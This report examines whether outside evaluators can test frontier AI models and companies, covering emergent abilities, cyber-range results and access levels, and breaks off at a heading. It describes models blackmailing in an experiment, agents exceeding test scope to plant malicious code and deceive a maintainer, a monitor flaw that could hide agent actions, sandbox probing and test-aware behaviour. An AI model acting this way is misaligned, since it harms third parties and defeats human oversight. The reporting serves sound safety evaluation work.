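# Can external auditors evaluate the emergent capabilities and interaction effects of frontier AI models at scale?

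## What external evaluation is and what it is asked to do

In external evaluation of frontier AI, people outside the companies that build the most capable models test those models or check how the companies develop and run them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that build such systems.

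An evaluation is usually an experiment in which researchers give a model questions to answer or a task to carry out, record what it does and analyse the results. Some experiments measure what the model can do, and others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or acting outside the assigned task. A developer that finds its model strong at hacking or biology may add safeguards (refusals, filters and account checks) that stop the public version from giving harmful help. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer whose model behaves badly might disclose the problem or postpone the release.

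### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, internal teams typically assess whether a model has crossed a threshold tied to severe harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and then whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. These teams know the model better than anyone, but they work for a company that wants to release it.

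A developer may also commission outsiders to help with a question of its own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company invited a panel of specialists to test biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. The specialists devised the scenarios and scored how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert and to a novice. OpenAI framed the question and reported the exercise in its own release documents.

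In an invited independent test, the outside evaluator chooses the method. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave early versions to several organisations, which ran their own tests of long unsupervised work, deception and hacking, among other things. OpenAI still chose whom to invite. Five private organisations often do this kind of work. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research tests whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a research nonprofit, studies how models behave and how well developers' own tests capture that behaviour. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests models for biological knowledge that could help someone cause an outbreak. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

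In 2026 some invitations began to include embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to internal systems, staff and documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the first group at OpenAI in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

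Governments also test models, mostly by agreement with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute is a public body that tests models but cannot compel developers to give it access. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before release, some of them in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has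 stopped publishing its research.

The EU AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, differs in having statutory powers. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models through their programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, notes that draft rules would also specify access to a model's internals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, works on common methods.

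The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) claims that AI safety assurances still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or vendors that companies select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test models. But a developer can decline a voluntary government test as easily as it can choose not to invite a private evaluator.

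### A model or a company

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as a stated amount of training compute (the computing power used to build the model). An audit is more demanding because the auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information the company does not publish.

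A company can be careless even when its model does well on every test. It may leave the model's files open to theft, or run a version internally that no outsider has seen. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

A pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026 illustrates the difference. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps). CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. A test of the models' abilities would probably have missed this vulnerability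 because it was in the company's own software.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists five things an auditor might examine: the AI system, the design of its training, the plan for who may use it and how, security, and the institutions that make the decisions. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments mainly covered what models can do and, increasingly, what they tend to do, but seldom governance or safety culture. They concluded that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, although they placed METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

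### What evaluators look for

An emergent capability is one that developers did not design into a model or predict from earlier or smaller models. Arithmetic is a familiar example. Developers trained language models to predict text, and the larger models could unexpectedly add numbers that the smaller ones could not.

Misuse potential is how much a model would help someone who wants to do harm. For example, a model might give a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus troubleshooting advice that would otherwise take a trained virologist. Misuse is hard to foresee because what a frontier model can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the other systems around it (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describes the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature.

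An interaction effect occurs when combining components produces an outcome that nobody could predict by adding up their separate effects. CAISI's testers found one in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. They discovered two security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the combination bypassed those protections and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. An evaluator who checked the software and the model separately could have approved both.

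### What "at scale" means

Doing this work at scale involves four demands, and an evaluator can meet one of them while failing the rest.

There are many models to evaluate, but Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. A single release can occupy several of them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as testers of its o3 model.

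There are also many kinds of risk, which Brundage and colleagues group into deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. A biologist who can judge whether a model's advice about viruses could be misused has no special expertise in the other three groups.

After an assessment, developers adjust the model, the software around it and the settings, often without giving outsiders access to reassess it. Most assessments describe a system at one point in time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

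Finally, the conclusion has to hold for millions of uses that no evaluator has observed. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a product with ten million daily conversations. Test conversations may also differ from real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says the difficulty grows as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents at once, because each step adds sources of variation.

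### Four tests of a successful evaluation

A successful evaluation misses few dangers, raises few false alarms, arrives in time to affect a decision, and gives a result that others can trust.

False negatives, or missed dangers, are the most serious failure because a developer may then release a model it would otherwise have held back. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) attribute many false negatives to limited access. For instance, an evaluator who sees only the public version of a model may think it is unable to do a task when it is refusing to.

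Evaluations can also do damage by raising false alarms. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him. This led to headlines about AI resorting to blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the milder options. The experiment shows what a model can do in a contrived situation, but it would be a false alarm if treated as a forecast of ordinary behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute complained that year that many studies in this area relied on anecdote, lacked control conditions and overinterpreted their results.

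Short deadlines can limit what an external evaluation covers. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, France's institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power and access to first establish which decision the test is meant to inform.

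Trust in an external evaluation depends on the evaluator's independence and disclosure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of the work, and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly recommends disclosing the system, its tools, the methods and resources, and the checks on the result.

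These aims conflict. An evaluator who reports a danger on weaker evidence will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access and more time reduce both kinds of error, but release schedules leave little extra time.

### The case for outsiders, and the case for caution

At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said that, in the usual practice, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This is a concern even when companies act in good faith, because the company deciding whether its product is too risky to release is also pursuing capability, speed and market share. Apollo Research adds that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues they do not want to slow down.

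Even a team free of such pressure has blind spots. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that after Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said no single research team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests. Outsiders who work with several companies can also compare them. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately secret, so publishing more cannot replace independent experts who see those details on everyone else's behalf.

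Many of the people who make this case evaluate models for a living. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. It therefore matters that developers agree with the main point. OpenAI calls outside assessment a protection against "self-confirmation". The flaws that outsiders found in ChatGPT Agent and in OpenAI's monitoring system are better evidence, because the company had missed them. But these are individual cases, and nobody knows how many flaws the outsiders missed. Apollo Research itself warns that audits can create false confidence.

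Security is developers' most serious reason to hesitate. An evaluator who can retrain a model or probe its filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. The tests themselves can also be hazardous. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had identified incidents where model activity during cyber evaluations went beyond the intended testing boundaries.

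Trade secrets are another concern. Charnock and colleagues note that some technical outputs, such as the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, can reveal its size and design. Companies also fear that staff of embedded evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes two remedies under discussion in October 2026. Company employees would watch the embedded staff at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. The second remedy would shrink an already small pool of qualified people. Evaluators may also need the information a company regards as secret to judge the risk.

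The last reason is staff time, since someone has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage all three problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a single liaison for the evaluators. The OpenAI pilot used similar methods, including on-site escorts and company-issued devices that never left the premises. Hosting two researchers for three weeks is a modest burden, but hosting several teams at every major release would require permanent staff.

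## Deciding what to test when capabilities appear unplanned

Evaluators have to choose tests before they know which abilities to look for. Developers train a frontier model as a whole and find out afterwards what it can do, so nobody can give evaluators a complete list of its abilities.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators usually decide what to test. They list the ways a model might cause harm and design a proxy task for each, a safe exercise that should require the same skills. Then they try to get the model to do the task. If it succeeds, the developer holds the model back or adds protections. If it fails, people tend to assume that the model cannot cause that kind of harm.

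Evaluators can also use this procedure to get early warning about future models by testing for precursors, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers without human help. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

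A precursor helps only if it appears early enough for someone to act. That depends on whether abilities grow gradually or arrive all at once, which researchers have argued about since 2022.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, became able to add three-digit numbers at about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Wei and colleagues concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

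Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. Graders had usually counted a sum as correct only if every digit was right. Under that rule, if a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score on five-digit answers rises from about 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a steady climb. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

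Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance level, even under graded scoring, until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. Some models learned a task while others of the same size did not, and the odds of learning it changed gradually as the models grew. Someone with only one run at each size could therefore see a jump or a smooth line, depending on luck. This matters for frontier models because developers can rarely afford to train their largest model several times.

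Prediction has also been difficult in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to use smaller models' results to predict how well large models would do on particular tasks, and found that only 39% of the cases closely followed the expected trend.

Schaeffer's argument is partly good news for evaluators, because a better scoring rule may reveal progress that a pass-or-fail rule hides. But for some dangers, the pass-or-fail result is what matters. An attacker who gets only halfway into a company's network has not taken it over, so its owner will experience the improvement in AI attackers as a jump even if every underlying skill improved smoothly.

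### A network attack in 32 steps

Long tasks make this effect much larger. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the chance of completing one step raised to the 32nd power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
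| 80% | 0.08% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

A model whose reliability on each step improves from 80% to 90% still almost never finishes an attack, so an evaluator who records only completed attacks would see almost no change, even though the average number of steps completed more than doubles. When reliability rises from 95% to 99%, the model goes from occasionally finishing to usually finishing.

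One such test, AISI's The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from the first survey of the network to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 steps on average and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

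These results roughly fit the simple model. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a reliability of about 95% per step, and an average of 22 to nearly 98%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about one attempt in five and Mythos Preview almost one in two. Both did worse, although ten attempts each are too few to rule out bad luck. Some steps are also likely to be much harder than others. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with three complete attempts, so its other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

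The partial scores did give a warning. Until April 2026, every model scored zero on the pass-or-fail measure, so an evaluator who relied on it would have had no reason to expect a change. But the step counts showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway, and the arithmetic shows that a model at that level needs only to halve its error rate per step to finish fairly often.

However, Opus 4.6, which got halfway, came out in February, only about two months before a model that finished. That may be enough time to tell companies to update their software, but it was not enough to prepare a harder test, since AISI's next major one took five months to build. The step counts also didn't indicate when a model would finish, because the average of 16 would have been the same if the next improvement had taken a year.

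Partial scores can also mislead when a model has to complete the steps in order. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment, so AISI warned that its failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint (a version saved at a different point in training) later solved both networks. An evaluator who had concluded from the first result that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong about the newer checkpoint, which has the same name.

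AISI's biology tests use partial credit differently, scoring each part of a job separately. In its trends report, models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but often failed to join them in the correct order. Evaluators can learn from a result like this which skill to watch in the next model, whereas from a total score they would learn only that something was missing.

### Predicting the next model

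Evaluators can give partial credit only to a model that already exists, so they often plan tests for the next one by extending a trend across past models. In its trends report, AISI measured cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The longest tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time and said readers should not treat the report as a forecast.

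The caution was justified, because by May 2026 AISI was reporting that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A task length that doubles every eight months grows almost threefold in a year, but one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. An evaluator who prepared for the slower trend would run out of difficult tests well before the end of the year.

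Evaluators also cannot use a trend to predict abilities that nobody has measured before. A trend requires several past results on the same kind of task, so it works best for dangers that evaluators have been watching for years.

Expert judgement did no better in the clearest recent case. After models began solving The Last Ones, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

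On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

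The forecast was less wrong than this suggests. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, so the test was easier than the one AISI had made its prediction about. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI will correct the error in future versions. The test also had no human defenders, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a test that its successor passed every time, and AISI's specialists did not expect the change.

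Zero Energy also shows a limit of partial credit. The Last Ones has a planned route, so AISI could list 32 steps and count how many a model completed. Without a planned route, evaluators have a much harder time judging how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. They may therefore lose some early warning as they make tests more realistic.

Another way to predict an ability is to fine-tune a weaker model, which means training it further on examples of the task. If a little extra training teaches the model the task, a somewhat larger model may be able to do it without that training. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested this on standard language benchmarks in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). In some cases, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

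This method has two drawbacks for outside evaluators. A forecast based on computing power alone would miss any changes in data or training methods between one frontier model and the next. Evaluators also need examples of the task to train a model on it, so they must already know which ability worries them.

### Exploring without a fixed question

Of these methods, only exploration can reveal an ability nobody has named. An evaluator gives experts or AI agents time with a model and lets them investigate whatever looks odd. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment for tests) to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A test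 with a fixed answer sheet would not have measured this ability unless someone had thought of it beforehand.

Experts can make exploration more systematic. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods from industries such as chemicals, in which specialists go through a system part by part and ask what would happen if there were more of something, less of it or none at all. In other methods, they start from a disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. These methods suit systems with clear boundaries and predictable parts, which general-purpose models lack. Working backwards also works poorly when causes reinforce each other.

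Auditors can also get ideas for tests from past accidents. But public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on voluntary reports, so they contain the events that attracted attention, which may not be the most common or the most serious. They also cannot include kinds of accidents that have never happened.

Exploration produces examples of a behavior without measuring how often it occurs. A tester who sees a model do something alarming once cannot tell whether it would happen in one conversation in ten or one in a million. Exploration is therefore most useful when it leads to a proper test, as happened at AISI in 2026.

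### A danger that was not on the list

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models to see how well they could solve it. The agents had internet access because they needed to download tools.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

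While testing whether models could solve a hacking challenge, AISI learned that some of them would deceive strangers to do so. General security monitoring detected this behaviour three days after it began. The challenge score would not have revealed it, and none of the systems designed to watch the test did. AISI has since been checking its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

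AISI's own setup contributed to the agents' behaviour. Errors in some of the instructions led the agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond it, and the company filters that normally block hacking were off. But in some runs the agents behaved this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI could say that the behaviour was possible, but not how likely it was in other settings.

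AISI then built a test to find out, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). It used an AI model to write 100 scenarios resembling the July incident. In each one, the model under test faced a difficult hacking challenge with a defined target, and earlier attempts had failed. A second AI model simulated the outside world, so nothing could reach a real system. AISI again had OpenAI's hacking filters switched off.

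GPT-6 Astra went outside its assigned scope and attempted to plant malicious code in someone else's software in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though it faced fewer scenarios. These figures may be too low because some runs ended before the model had finished trying. AISI clarified the instructions in the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble by adding a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Such attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

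The main doubt about this result is whether Astra believed the scenarios were real. It often wrote in its reasoning that parts of the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes used this to justify an attack. That may explain some of the increase over earlier models. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and breaking the rules of the exercise was a failure to follow instructions whatever it believed.

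By contrast, OpenAI reported that in its own tests Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better on average but worse in one rare situation, which an average over many tasks will hide. OpenAI's simulation drew on the company's everyday coding work, while AISI chose hacking challenges in which a model had run out of legitimate options. AISI knew to test that situation because of the July incident two months earlier. Without that incident, Astra might have reached the public with only OpenAI's reassuring result.

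### Why a clean result is not an all-clear

The Astra test succeeded, but it looked for something that had already happened. Souly and colleagues say they looked for one specific type of bad behaviour and are "very unlikely" to have found all the relevant ones. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved technical problem in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

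Running more tests can eventually expose even a rare danger that is on the evaluator's list, but a million conversations of the wrong kind may never expose one that is missing from it. A clean result means that the model did not show the listed dangers under the tested conditions. It does not give a probability for any other danger, because nobody knows how many others there are or how they compare with the listed ones.

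Researchers have produced several large catalogues of AI risks, which help evaluators avoid obvious gaps. But Ziosi and colleagues note that a catalogue can look complete even when there is little data behind it. They also find that company safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and cover less systematically what a model is connected to and how people use it. The July incident involved open internet access, a nearly hopeless task and a persistent agent, and a list of abilities would probably not have included that combination.

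Barnett and Thiergart set out what must be true for a clean result to show that a model is safe. The list of dangers must be complete. Any model that can do the dangerous thing must also be able to do the proxy task used to test for it, because otherwise it might fail the test and still cause the harm by another route. The evaluators must also have brought out the model's full ability, and a small computing budget is a common reason they don't. For forecasts about future models, the precursor ability must appear before the dangerous one, early enough for evaluators to notice it and for the developer to stop.

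They think evaluators could sometimes defend these assumptions when the danger is a human criminal, because specialists know how criminals work and the criminal also has to think of the plan. The assumptions are much harder to defend when a model acts on its own, since it may find a route that no person has considered. When they wrote this in 2024, the worry was mostly theoretical. Zero Energy is now an example of models finding a route into a network that its designers had not planted.

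A short list of tests can support a broad conclusion in one case, when a model fails tests of general skills. If it is bad at planning, writing code and following a long task, it probably cannot carry out any complicated attack, including those not on the list. Evaluators could make this argument about early language models, but it weakens with each general test a model passes, and current frontier models pass many of them.

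Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and that regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing and justifying the assumptions would be useful even to people who oppose the halt. A developer would have to state which dangers it had considered and why it thought the list was long enough, and outsiders could then point out what was missing. The halt is harder to defend on this basis alone. By their own account, nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for any advanced model, so a strict version of the rule would stop all frontier development, including that of harmless models.

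In the meantime, evaluators can set aside time for exploration, read the records of what a model did as well as its scores, and turn each surprise into a repeatable test. AISI did all of this between July and September 2026, and OpenAI released a new model during the two months it took.

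## Getting enough access to the model and the company

An evaluator with good tests can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows them too little. In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues divide what a developer can provide into access to the model, information about it, and time. They sort model access into three levels of depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's calculations and gives them some ability to retrain it. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change all of the calculations.

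Stephen Casper and colleagues made the original case against interface-only audits in 2024. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a post by Apollo Research, one of the organisations involved, argues that evaluators need to establish how a model behaves and why. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave badly elsewhere, and evaluators may be unable to tell from its answers alone why it behaved well.

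### From the public interface to the model's reasoning

Anyone with an account can test a released model and see what an ordinary customer could get it to do. But its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and limits on requests may prevent evaluators from running enough tests for reliable statistics. Customers are also already using the model by the time evaluators find any danger in it.

Earlier access solves only the last of these problems. Even with unlimited requests, an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on how well they choose prompts. Black-box tests are especially unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. If the trigger is a random string of eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities.

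To measure ability, evaluators need a helpful-only model with the classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers) switched off. They also need the ordinary version to measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, because testing the helpful-only model shows only what an attacker would gain by defeating them.

Many models also write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read the raw text has a better chance of telling whether a model could not do a task, declined to do it or deliberately did it badly. The text may also include a remark that the model seems to be in a test.

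Being able to edit the model's reasoning is even more useful. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from about 25% to 19%. An evaluator who couldn't edit the reasoning would have seen only the 13% rate in the first experiment.

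### Retraining the model and looking inside it

A model may fail a test only because nobody has trained it for that kind of task. An evaluator can better estimate the most the model could do by fine-tuning it on examples. This matters most when other people can fine-tune the model too, either because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or because it has published the model's weights.

Grey-box access can also include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option on a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer, but one who can read the probabilities will find the 0.1% in a single query. The probabilities are less useful for a long task, where the outcome depends on thousands of words and the evaluator still has to run the task many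 times.

White-box access covers a model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it works) and gradients (which show how small changes inside it would alter its output). Anthropic used activations to look for test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

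The 6.5% is an estimate, because this kind of detector picks up a pattern that researchers associate with test awareness, and they may have misread the pattern. Outsiders have had little chance to check. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the evidence came from open models and developers' own work.

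Apollo Research proposes that when a developer uses a method in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This is a reasonable minimum, since the developer has already built the tool and judged its results useful. The proposal would not help with methods that no developer has tried.

### What the company knows about its model

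Evaluators make some mistakes because they lack information. If they haven't seen the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), they may conclude that the model doesn't know about a subject when it has been told to avoid it. An outline of the training data helps them decide what to test. For example, it could show that the developer left some papers on dangerous viruses in the data.

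Evaluators can also compare their results with the developer's own, although the developer may share very little. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not judge from this assurance how well OpenAI had run its own tests. With full transcripts, an evaluator can see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly designed.

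METR saw much more when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of a later report and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

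An evaluator can use this material to judge whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. But if the company is wrong about how its systems work, the same mistake will probably be in its documents and in what its staff say.

### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
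|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Use before release, versions saved during training, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, control over how the model selects words, filter responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, outline of training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | Tool configurations and settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
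| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Large jump in ability | Step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The paper matches the levels to three standards of access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though the Code could be read differently. Because the paper is based on public reports, companies may have given some evaluators more access than it records.

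Level 2 looks achievable because companies have already granted most of the types of model access it requires to somebody, including fine-tuning and next-word probabilities. But more access of one kind cannot make up for every gap in another. A complete list of the training data is a poor substitute for examining the internals of a model that may have a backdoor, and an evaluator with three days will not read a thousand pages of internal reports. Next-word probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of samples the evaluator needs.

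Level 1, the lowest level, requires 20 days of access. Evaluators have often had about a week, which is too short for Level 1 even if they have a helpful-only model and access to raw reasoning.

### Time as a kind of access

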